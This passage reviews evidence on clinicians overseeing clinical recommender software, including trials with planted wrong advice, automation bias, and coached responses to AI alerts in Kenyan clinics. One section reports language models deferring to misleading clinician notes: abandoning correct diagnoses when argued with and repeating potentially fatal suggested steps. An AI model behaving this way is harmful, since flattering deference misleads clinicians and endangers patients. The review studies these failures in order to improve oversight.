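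Operational tasks such as refill reminders can carry clinical risk. Suppose a patient stops his new tablets because they make him dizzy, and the software detects the missed refill and calls to remind him. Persuading him to take the tablets again could lead to a fall. The call should therefore include a question about why he stopped, and any symptom he reports should go to a clinician.

"Clinician review" can mean that the software waits until the clinician decides, or that it goes ahead unless the clinician objects before a deadline. The clinician has the same buttons in both cases, but in the second, the software treats no response as approval.

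Suppose that software sends a clinic 100 proposals, of which 5 are wrong. The clinicians open 60 of them and catch 60% of the wrong ones they open. If the wrong proposals are spread evenly, 3 are among the 60 and 2 among the 40 that nobody opens.

| If nobody answers | Wrong proposals carried out | Right proposals delayed |
|---|---|---|
| The software goes ahead | 3.2 | 0 |
| The software waits | 1.2 | 38 |

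(The table leaves out right proposals that clinicians refuse by mistake, which are the same under both arrangements.)

Going ahead carries out 2 more wrong proposals, while waiting delays 38 right ones. Going ahead therefore does less total harm only if a wrong action is less than 19 times as harmful as a delay. In general, this threshold is (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, so it falls to 4 if 20% are wrong.

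The software can reasonably send a reminder for a blood test without waiting for a clinician's answer, because a mistake would waste only a little of the patient's time. It should wait for an answer before starting a new drug in a man with heart failure and damaged kidneys, because a mistake could be hundreds of times worse than a few days' delay. Sometimes waiting is dangerous too. If his eGFR dropped below 30, he should stop metformin, and a message left unread for two weeks would not protect him. An unanswered message should go to a colleague, and then to someone whose job is to respond the same day.

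Treating silence as acceptance also makes the clinic's records misleading. About 98 of the 100 proposals appear as accepted, although nobody looked at 40 of them. A manager could mistake this for strong approval unless the record also shows which proposals the clinicians opened. Even opening a proposal is weak evidence that a clinician checked it if they closed it after two seconds.

The oxytocin design has the same problem when the period for a dose range ends while the physician is busy with another patient. Zhu and colleagues expect the physician to set a new range so that treatment can continue. An infusion pump built on this design would need a rule for what to do if the physician doesn't set one, and continuing with the old range would again treat the physician's silence as approval.

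### The cost of control

Each chance for a clinician to intervene takes time. In the test of the Optum prototype, orders for the first set of patients took an average of 131 seconds with the prototype and 136 with the ordinary record, no real difference. People who used the prototype twice got faster, averaging 108 seconds for the second set. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the prototype may save time after practice. That is possible, but no group used the ordinary record twice, so the study can't separate the effect of the prototype from that of having already done eight similar patients. Ratings of mental effort did not differ between the groups either.

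Those two minutes did not include talking to a patient. One of the surgeons who tried I-C-IT imagined spending 15 minutes going through the charts with a patient, which is longer than many general practice appointments. If a clinic adopts such a tool without lengthening appointments, its clinicians will probably skip the conversation and use only the ranking.

A doctor in the Bristol interviews said that clicking through several pages would be distracting, and a nurse said people were tired of using so many different systems. Clark and colleagues recommend a short summary inside the existing record, with more detail for those who want it. This saves effort, but the extra detail will often go unread, so any contraindication should always be in the summary. The number of similar patients could be left to the detailed view if the summary warns when that number is small.

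The French tests suggest that users may give up when a tool takes a lot of effort to use. *Why GPs do not follow computerized guidelines* reports that 266 general practitioners took part in a two-month online evaluation of ASTI's on-demand mode and produced 1,981 prescriptions. If everyone had completed all five cases both with and without the system, there would have been 2,660, so many participants seem to have left before the end. They were volunteers interested in the subject, and busy colleagues would probably be less patient.

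Review between appointments could become the largest demand on a doctor's time. Singh and colleagues estimate that a patient with a long-term heart or metabolic disease generates dozens to hundreds of decision points a year. At two minutes per decision, a doctor with 600 such patients and 50 decisions a year for each would spend 1,000 hours a year reviewing them all, more than half of a full-time job. If the software handled 90% of the decisions by itself, the doctor would still need 100 hours to review the rest, plus a little time to check a sample of the automatic ones.

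It makes sense to spend more of this effort on some patients than on others. For a 45-year-old with no other illness, whose two best drugs are about equally good, the clinician may only need to look quickly at the list and ask about tablets or injections. The man with heart failure needs a clinician who checks the rules, sets the weights with him and notices that the best drug for his heart was initially ranked last.

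## Experiments with clinicians on simulated cases

Experiments on simulated cases can safely give clinicians deliberately wrong advice to see whether they catch it, though not all do. None of the design studies did this.

### The OrderRex trial

Kumar and colleagues ran a randomised trial of OrderRex, the Stanford program that suggests hospital orders based on which items tend to occur together. They paid 43 physicians (24 residents and 19 fully trained doctors) $195 each for a one-hour session using a mock-up of their hospital's ordering screen. After two practice cases, each physician treated five simulated patients: one with a dangerously fast, irregular heartbeat, one with a fever after chemotherapy, one vomiting blood, one with bacterial meningitis and one with a blood clot in the lung.

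The researchers turned on the recommender for three of each physician's five cases, chosen at random. It showed ten orders likely to come next and ten less common orders closely associated with similar cases, and it updated both lists after every order. Physicians could ignore the lists, and in all five cases they could search for orders by name or open the hospital's order sets.

The simulated patients' conditions changed depending on what the physician ordered. The patient with meningitis, for example, improved if the physician immediately ordered a lumbar puncture and antibiotics, and got worse if the physician waited 45 minutes for a head scan first. Four physicians who co-wrote the study scored every order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate). Their independent scores agreed only moderately, so they met and settled on a joint score.

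| Median per case | Recommender off | Recommender on | Estimated effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per order | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.20) |
| Number of orders | 15 | 16 | × 1.09 (1.01 to 1.17) |
| Total score | 82 | 91 | × 1.06 (1.01 to 1.12) |
| Orders scoring above zero | 11 | 12 | × 1.08 (0.996 to 1.17) |
| Orders scoring zero or less | 2 | 3 | × 0.99 (0.81 to 1.22) |
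| Mouse clicks | 56 | 49 | × 0.90 (0.83 to 0.99) |
| Minutes | 5.7 | 6.35 | × 1.05 (0.94 to 1.19) |

The estimates in the last column allow for differences between physicians and between cases, so they do not match the medians exactly.

The trial's main outcome was the average score per order. Judging by the confidence interval, this average is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 0.4 points, a small change on a scale of −10 to +10. But an average score can fall when care improves. For example, a physician who places ten orders worth 7 points each and then adds a useful one worth 4 lowers the average to 6.7. The total score has the opposite weakness, because it rises with every mildly useful order, even one the patient didn't need. Kumar and colleagues point out that one extra order per case could become expensive across a whole hospital.

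Physicians used the recommender's suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases where it was available (98%), and 96% of physicians agreed that it would be useful in their job. This is good evidence of acceptance, at least among volunteers who had just been shown how the tool worked. It shows little about how much they relied on the suggestions, because choosing a single blood test from the lists counted as use.

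The researchers did not plant any wrong suggestions, so the trial did not test whether physicians would catch one. The physicians also had few chances to do harm. No order in the chemotherapy case had a negative score, and only one in the blood clot case did. Because there were so few harmful orders, the researchers grouped them with neutral ones, so the lack of an increase in that group is weak evidence of safety.

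Researchers could use the same cases for a proper test. Metoprolol, which slows the heart, makes the patient with the irregular heartbeat worse because his blood pressure is already too low. They could put metoprolol near the top of the list for half of the physicians and compare how many in each group ordered it.

In *Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System*, an earlier report from the same project, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave 34 physicians five simulated emergency cases, again switching the recommender on at random. Physicians placed 17.1 orders per case with the recommender and 15.8 without it, and took about the same time. The recommender's lists supplied 59% of the orders and manual search 41%. Physicians ordered 25% of the items on the recommender's lists, compared with 17% of the manual search results. In the later trial, the recommender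 still supplied more of the orders than manual search, but physicians had to look through about as many irrelevant items with either.

Kumar and colleagues cite the earlier work as pilot testing, which showed that physicians could reliably finish at most five cases in an hour. The two reports share a hospital, a recommender and most of their authors, and some physicians may have taken part in both. They should therefore count as one line of evidence. The larger trial adds the scores for appropriateness.

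### Planted errors in antidepressant advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited 220 American clinicians online, 195 of them psychiatrists, and asked each to choose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios. Five scenarios came without advice. The other 12 came with a recommendation presented as the output of a machine-learning model. The researchers had written these recommendations themselves and deliberately made a third of them wrong.

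Five specialists in psychiatric drugs, with an average of 26 years in practice, had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). Right recommendations were drugs they rated best, and wrong ones were drugs they rated poor. For example, the wrong recommendation for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure. The screen also showed four other options, all reasonable, so a clinician who distrusted the top recommendation could choose a better drug from the same screen.

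| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |

Wrong advice clearly lowered the clinicians' scores, while right advice raised them by a smaller amount that could be due to chance. With one wrong recommendation for every two right ones, the effects cancelled out (clinicians scored 0.356 with advice and 0.357 without it). If both estimated effects are accurate, this kind of advice would help on average as long as fewer than about 32% of the recommendations were wrong.

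The clinicians would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation, far more than they did. They were misled by some of the wrong advice and passed over much of the right advice. Their confidence was about the same whether the advice was right, wrong or absent, so it would not have shown which decisions needed checking.

Jacobs and colleagues also varied the explanation that came with the advice. Some clinicians might expect an explanation to expose a bad recommendation, but none of the four versions brought scores back up to the level without advice:

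| Explanation shown with wrong advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history that influenced the prediction | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for insomnia | 0.327 |

Only the version with four facts was significantly worse than no advice at all. The differences between the versions are too small to rank them reliably, but this one may plausibly do harm because the facts are true of the patient, so they look like reasons for the drug even when they are not. Clinicians can check a prescribing rule against what they know. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, reports a similar result from a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual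 explanations did not remove the effect.

Familiarity with machine learning did not obviously help either. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. More familiar clinicians were also more confident, but their scores were lower, apparently because they rejected good advice as well as bad.

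The 5% figure is oddly close to chance, however. Someone who picked one of the 24 rated drugs at random would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. The researchers recruited through social media and gave each participant a $20 gift card, so some of the self-declared experts may have clicked through without reading. The result is a poor basis for deciding whether training clinicians in machine learning makes them better or worse overseers.

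### Language models that are sometimes wrong

Most experiments with language models have compared physicians' performance with and without the model. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual reference sources. In another by the same group, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI served as a first or second opinion.

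Averages like these can hide cases in which a physician abandoned a correct answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians less accurate despite their training in AI literacy. Their own experiment recorded what physicians thought before they saw the advice, so it shows who changed their minds and in which direction, although it was not randomised and did not deliberately introduce errors into the advice.

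Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly about diagnosis and treatment. After each answer, the physician saw the answer chosen by a language model called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physician marked whether each passage supported the model's answer, then kept or changed their own.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they received advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Part of the improvement may come from looking at the question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without advice.

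Most of the 736 decisions say nothing about oversight, because a physician who already agrees with the software has nothing to accept or resist. In *Decision effect of a deep-learning model*, where 22 emergency physicians decided whether children in simulated cases needed a head scan, the physician's first decision already matched the software's advice in 62% of responses. The useful cases are those where one side is right and the other wrong. Chanda and colleagues had 219 of these:

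| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Software right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Software wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Overall, physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the software was wrong, a resistance rate of 64.6%. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, the rate was 34.8%. Because these physicians had already worked out the correct answer, switching to the software's wrong one is close to automation bias in the strict sense.

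The physicians had some reason to defer. In the 144 disagreements where a citation seemed supportive, the software was right 121 times. Following the software in all 219 cases would have produced 171 right answers, while the physicians got 141. By accuracy alone, the best policy would therefore be to accept every answer, which would leave all 48 of the software's errors uncaught. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful those errors are, which a multiple-choice score does not measure.

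Deference to the software could also have influenced how physicians judged the citations. They judged them after seeing the software's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have read the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues recognise that only an experiment that randomly assigns good and bad citations could separate the two explanations. The figure of 34.8% is also based on 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%.

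Still, the finding matters for any recommender that shows its sources. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without supporting the recommendation. For example, a guideline that lists a drug as a treatment for rosacea does not show that the drug suits a pregnant patient with rosacea. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing software that distinguishes sources that establish the answer from those that only cover the same subject.

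All the physicians in this study committed to an answer before seeing the advice. This is a common proposal for reducing automation bias, but the study cannot show whether it helped, because it had no comparison group that saw the advice first. Committing to an answer was not enough to prevent the bias, since physicians still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers after seeing the advice.

Clinicians' measured resistance to wrong advice also depends heavily on the denominator researchers use. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an image-reading model. Of 5,264 observations, 12 (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so this harm occurred in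 10% of the observations where it was possible. The 0.2% figure mostly reflects the model's accuracy. A hospital that wants to know how well its pathologists check the model needs the 10% figure, and ideally a third that excludes cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway.

### When the clinician's view changes the advice

CORA did not receive the physicians' answers. In ordinary use, however, clinicians often tell a language model what they suspect and plan to do before asking for its opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how this information affects the model's answer. In the main experiments, the researchers gave language models written notes of the kind a clinician might supply, and no clinicians took part.

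The study tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A variant is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. Each variant first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's notes and an instruction to carry out its own analysis. Expert notes included the correct diagnosis. Misleading notes left it out and proposed steps that an inexperienced clinician might take, some of them dangerous.

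With expert notes, the correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list more often in all 21 variants, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. With misleading notes, it appeared less often, by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 variants. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, but there was no drop for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting.

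The gain of 20.4 points does not necessarily show better reasoning, because a model could achieve it by copying the diagnosis from the expert's list. Lopez and colleagues say they cannot easily separate copying from better reasoning. The models did repeat a good deal from the expert's notes. They shared at least three next steps with the expert in 20.3% of runs before seeing the notes and in 53.8% afterwards.

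Clinicians tend to treat a second opinion that agrees with theirs as confirmation, so it matters whether a model is only repeating their diagnosis. Suppose a clinician choosing between two diagnoses is right in 80 of 100 cases. A model that works independently is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the clinician's. The table shows what happens if the model sometimes copies the clinician instead of following its own analysis.

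| Model copies the clinician | Clinician's 20 errors that the model disputes | Chance that the clinician is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 | 94% |
| In half of cases | 8 | 86% |
| Always | 0 | 80% |

A model that always copies the clinician's diagnosis does not make the clinician any more likely to be right. The clinician may still feel more certain, particularly if the model's output is presented as an independent analysis. An order recommender that builds on the clinician's first few orders has a milder version of the same weakness.

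Lopez and colleagues also had the models defend their diagnoses against an argument. When GPT-4o had the wrong diagnosis and received an argument for the right one, it changed its answer every time. When it had the right diagnosis and received a good argument for a wrong one, it changed its answer 97% of the time. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence of who was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering gave up a right diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but accepted a valid correction only 26% to 28% of the time.

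The misleading notes also contained harmful steps, which clinicians had graded by how severe the harm could be. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but the gap between them suggests that a hospital should run this test on the model and settings it plans to use.

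As one of several remedies, the researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs. Across all the models, this filter reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps from the expert notes.

That improvement is partly due to how the researchers counted. The 32.1% includes any step that appeared at least once in 20 runs. A clinician who asks the model once would see a step that appears in 2 of 20 runs only a tenth of the time, so the filter improves on ordinary use by less than the drop from 32.1% to 5.3% suggests. The filter also does little when a model consistently suggests the same harmful step. With GPT-4o, 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps still passed the filter.

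The researchers also tested two remedies that changed the wording of the input to three models. One added a sentence to the notes saying that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, and the other added an instruction describing the user as an inexperienced clinician. GPT-5 without extra reasoning had listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on its own and in 65.1% after misleading notes, and either change closed this gap. Neither reduced the benefit of expert notes. The changes were less reliable at stopping models from repeating the most dangerous steps, and one version slightly increased the share of potentially fatal steps that GPT-5 repeated.

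Lopez and colleagues suggest that the software should ask clinicians to say when they are unsure, but a clinician who has missed the diagnosis often feels sure. Since the added sentence did no harm when the notes were good, it may be safer for the software to add it every time.

They also recommend that clinicians who use an easily swayed model ask for its recommendation before giving their own opinion. This protects the model's independence but puts the clinician's at risk, because the clinician sees the advice before forming a view. To protect both, the clinician can write down a provisional decision, have the model work from the case without seeing it, and only then compare the two. Neither this study nor the one on CORA compared that arrangement with the alternatives.

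### Reviewing a consultation after it has ended

The clinicians in these experiments dealt with one question at a time. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a larger role for the software: it interviews the patient, and a physician reviews the result later. The researchers, most of them at Google, called the system g-AMIE. It asks about symptoms and medical history by text, and a separate program screens its replies to keep it from giving the patient a diagnosis or treatment advice. g-AMIE then writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

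A primary care physician sees all of this on one screen, next to the full transcript. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no advice until the physician has decided.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario also went to an early-career primary care physician and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Both had to follow the same unusual rule of interviewing the patient without giving advice. The reviewing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know who had done each interview. Other physicians then judged the results.

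| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Important warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

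g-AMIE is built on Gemini, and a Gemini model helped score the diagnoses against the correct answers, but the physician judges also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human interviewers because they do not normally work under this rule, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

The last row is the most relevant to oversight. The reviewers put real effort into the notes and reported that, on average, 40% of the sections needed edits that were likely to matter clinically. Yet their edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 g-AMIE scenarios, made them worse in 13, and left their quality unchanged in 43. Editing was more useful when a human had done the interview.

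One likely reason is that g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so edits were less likely to improve them and more likely to make them worse. The reviewers did help in some ways. They often added instructions about when a patient needed more urgent care, and they shortened notes that were too long. But the study does not support the assumption that a physician's edits make a note safer.

Approval was not a reliable sign of quality. Judges considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios, although this was still better than for the two human groups. They also often found that the reviewer had not edited the note properly. Reviewers accepted 56 of the 60 messages, but the leading diagnosis was correct in only 49 scenarios, so some accepted messages were probably based on a wrong leading diagnosis, even if the proposed tests would have revealed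 the error later.

Reviewers depend on the interviewing software to ask the right questions. g-AMIE missed about a third of the warning symptoms that examiners wanted it to cover, so the transcripts lacked that information. A reviewer has to notice what is missing and arrange a follow-up. A list of the standard questions the software did not ask would make the gaps easier to find than reading the whole conversation.

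Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. This is a considerable saving, but it comes from comparing two separate studies. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if a clinic used the saved time to give each physician more cases to review.

### Workload, consequences and repeated exposure

The sessions in these experiments lasted about 20 minutes to an hour, and participants had little else to do. A clinician who resists wrong advice two-thirds of the time under these conditions may do worse at the end of a long clinic. Faas and colleagues warn that overseeing software for long periods can become monotonous and detached from the work people trained for. Some of their participants preferred to focus on borderline cases or the software's known weaknesses instead of checking everything. Clinicians could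 do the same, but only if someone has told them where the recommender tends to fail.

The decisions also had no consequences. Vedadi and colleagues asked their reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the patient, but real responsibility could change their behavior in either direction. A physician may check a prescription more carefully when a patient will take the drug, or may follow the software more readily because refusing its advice would be hard to defend if the patient got worse.

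Repeated exposure to the same system is probably the most important thing these experiments omit. Jacobs and colleagues made a third of their recommendations wrong and labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so that participants would not form an opinion of the software's accuracy. In a clinic, people use the same system every day and do form such an opinion. If a recommender were wrong as rarely as the lung pathology model, a clinician who saw ten recommendations a day would meet an error about once every four or five working days. After 40 sound recommendations in a row, the clinician may have stopped checking, or may have learned which patients the software handles badly and be better than a newcomer at catching its errors.

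*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for designing experiments for this situation. Such experiments have to be large. At that error rate, a clinician who saw 16 recommendations in a session would have about a 69% chance of seeing no errors, and researchers would need more than 4,000 recommendations to observe 100 responses to wrong advice. They could spread these over several weeks of short sessions with the same clinicians, and compare how many errors the clinicians caught in the first and last weeks.

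## Trials, usage records and failures in live care

In live care, nobody plants errors in the software's advice, so researchers don't know in advance which recommendations are wrong. They can measure patient outcomes and how often clinicians followed the advice, but someone has to review the cases afterwards to judge whether clinicians were right to follow it.

### Insulin doses on a hospital ward

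Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a program that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. They trained it on the records of 12,981 earlier inpatients in Shanghai, partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a dose by the glucose results expected to follow. They also trained it to imitate the doctors' doses, to keep its recommendations within a range that doctors would consider safe.

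The trial had 16 patients with type 2 diabetes, each treated for up to five days. Twice a day the doctor in charge reviewed the recommended doses on the hospital's ordering screen and could adopt or reject them. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24 hours, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

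The trial had no comparison group, and the patients had a lot of help besides the software. They ate standard hospital meals, nurses or doctors checked their glucose seven times a day, and a doctor reviewed their insulin every morning and evening. To calculate the sample size, Wang and colleagues assumed that doctors adjusting insulin in the usual way would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from about 11 mmol/L, and it fell by the same amount in the trial. The software may well have saved the doctors some work, but the trial gives no reason to think that it controlled glucose better than they would have.

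The doctors were in an unusually good position to oversee the recommender because they saw the effect of one dose before deciding on the next. They rejected about one recommendation in ten, but the adoption rate alone is not enough to judge their oversight, because it would be the same whether they rejected the dangerous recommendations or an arbitrary tenth.

In an earlier stage of the project, three endocrinologists judged 40 of the program's plans at the bedside, then repeated the exercise after working with the system for at least two weeks. The second time, they adopted 77.5% of the plans, clearly more than the first. Wang and colleagues attributed the increase to growing trust, but the doctors may also have been checking the plans less closely.

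The reviewing doctor's experience also matters. In a test on past cases, the program's doses differed from those of a specialist panel by an average of 1.18 units. The average difference was 1.46 units for doctors with one to three years' experience and 0.95 for those with eight to twenty years. The researchers suggest the system could especially help junior doctors, but on these figures, a junior doctor who replaces the program's dose with their own will often move further from what the specialists would give. A ward could let any doctor stop a dose that looks dangerous and have a senior colleague choose the replacement.

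### A language model in Kenyan primary care

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its software, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as the officer fills in the record. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for a comment the officer can open or ignore, or red for a pop-up the officer has to acknowledge. AI Consult critiques a plan the officer has already written, much as ASTI's rule-based critiquing mode did, and doesn't rank treatments.

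*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without decision support software and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the software and 2.0% of patients whose officer did not. But after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

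The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the software saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where the software group did most of its work, the raw comparison would make the software look worse than it was. Differences in severity can cause the same kind of reversal in drug comparisons, and randomising 103 people did not prevent it here. The estimate favoured the software at 14 of the 16 clinics.

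The researchers estimate 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. This range is compatible with a small benefit or none, and makes a large one unlikely.

Reviewers did rate the records more highly when officers had the software. Across 2,000 visits, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with it. The evidence of improvement was weaker for chronic disease. Officers with the software newly diagnosed hypertension in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% without it, and started treatment in 23 of 132 new cases, compared with 36 of 153. Either difference could be due to chance. Two weeks is also far too short to show whether treatment for hypertension or diabetes is working.

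Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the software. But hospital admissions and deaths are rare in primary care, and Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

### What coaching did to the response

An earlier and larger study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians who didn't know which visits had involved the software read a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the software group. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a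 difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond to the call.

The physicians rated strictly, and their ratings imply a meaningful treatment error in about 57% of visits without the software. They had only the written record to judge from, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, partly because it prompted them for more detail. Fuller notes can make the same care look better. Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable measure of quality. Patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they came for.

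The study's most useful contribution on oversight is its measure of how clinicians responded to the alerts. Penda counted the visits "left in red", meaning that the software's last rating of at least one part of the visit was still red. It also ran the software silently for clinicians in the comparison group, recording the alerts they would have seen. Seeing the alerts made little difference in the first weeks, when both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red.

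Managers then started to track each clinician's figure. They told clinicians how they ranked against colleagues, arranged weekly coaching and praised those who did well. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the software and stayed at 40% in the silent group. Without the silent group, a manager might have credited the software with all of the 80% of visits that ended without a red alert, although 60% of all visits would have ended that way anyway.

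This is persuasive evidence that coaching changes what clinicians do with advice, but it is less clear that the target was a good one. The physicians found an error in 68% of the treatment plans that clinicians left in red, and saw nothing seriously wrong with the other third or so. One clinician complained that the software flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep any medicine down. Switching such a patient to tablets might have cleared the alert but left the patient untreated.

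By the end of the study, the most responsive tenth of clinicians were leaving no visits in red. They may have been excellent clinicians, but a clinician who gave in to every alert would get the same figure. A green rating didn't guarantee safety either, since the physicians found errors in 34% of the treatment plans that the software had finally passed.

Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement in their later trial, which may be one reason the effect on patients was small. The median consultation in that trial lasted 11 minutes with or without the software. In the coached study, clinicians with the software spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the software had run most often. If coaching makes the advice effective, a clinic should also plan for the longer visits.

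### Two systems that run on guideline rules

MobiGuide and a Dutch system for general practice both apply rules that people wrote from clinical guidelines. They show how patients and clinicians use advice once it is part of ordinary care, but they provide no evidence about the accuracy of recommenders that learn from patient records.

In *MobiGuide*, Peleg, Shahar and colleagues (2017) gave a phone-based system to 10 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and 20 with gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy. The phone collected readings from sensors such as a heart monitor or glucose meter and sent the patient reminders and advice. Clinicians could see the same data between appointments. They changed the diagnosis of 2 of the 10 heart patients and brought forward a treatment change for 11 of the 20 women with diabetes.

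For the two heart patients, clinicians looked at several weeks of heart traces and recognised a different rhythm disorder from the one in the file. They were overseeing an earlier human decision, which they could not have done if the recommender had displayed only its conclusion. The pilot had 30 patients and no randomised comparison group, so it cannot show whether the earlier treatment changes improved anyone's health. It also did not measure whether clinicians would have spotted bad advice from the system.

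Doctors were much less receptive to the Dutch system. It applied 30 rules on caring for older people and preventing strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, and displayed short notifications in a small window at the side of the screen. In *Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system*, Arts, Medlock and colleagues (2018) report that general practitioners clicked on 4,119 of 126,158 notifications, or 3%, and that use declined over time. Each doctor received about 15 notifications a day, so a typical doctor opened about one every two working days.

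The designers tried to make the window unobtrusive by keeping it collapsed until the doctor moved the mouse over it. Doctors still found it intrusive because it floated above every other program, and one described dragging it out of sight. Of the 30 doctors whose survey answers the researchers analysed, 18 had stopped using the system during the trial. More than three-quarters of the doctors who explained why they left notifications unopened mentioned lack of time, and the next most common reason was that there were too many notifications.

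Doctors were particularly impatient with advice based only on age, which they called useless for a healthy, active older person. Some diabetes reminders covered foot checks that practice staff were already doing. Ignoring these reminders was sensible, but it also meant ignoring the window where a more important notification might appear.

Each notification named its subject in one to three words, and a doctor could act on that without opening it, so a click rate of 3% does not mean that doctors refused 97% of the advice. One doctor described using the list as a prompt to invite patients back for a proper review of their medicines. The software would have recorded the notifications that led to such a visit as ignored.

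### What an override rate leaves out

Medication alerts have the longest usage records. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts, depending on the study. A careful clinician would override most alerts if most were irrelevant, so high override rates don't prove alert fatigue on their own, though people often cite them as proof.

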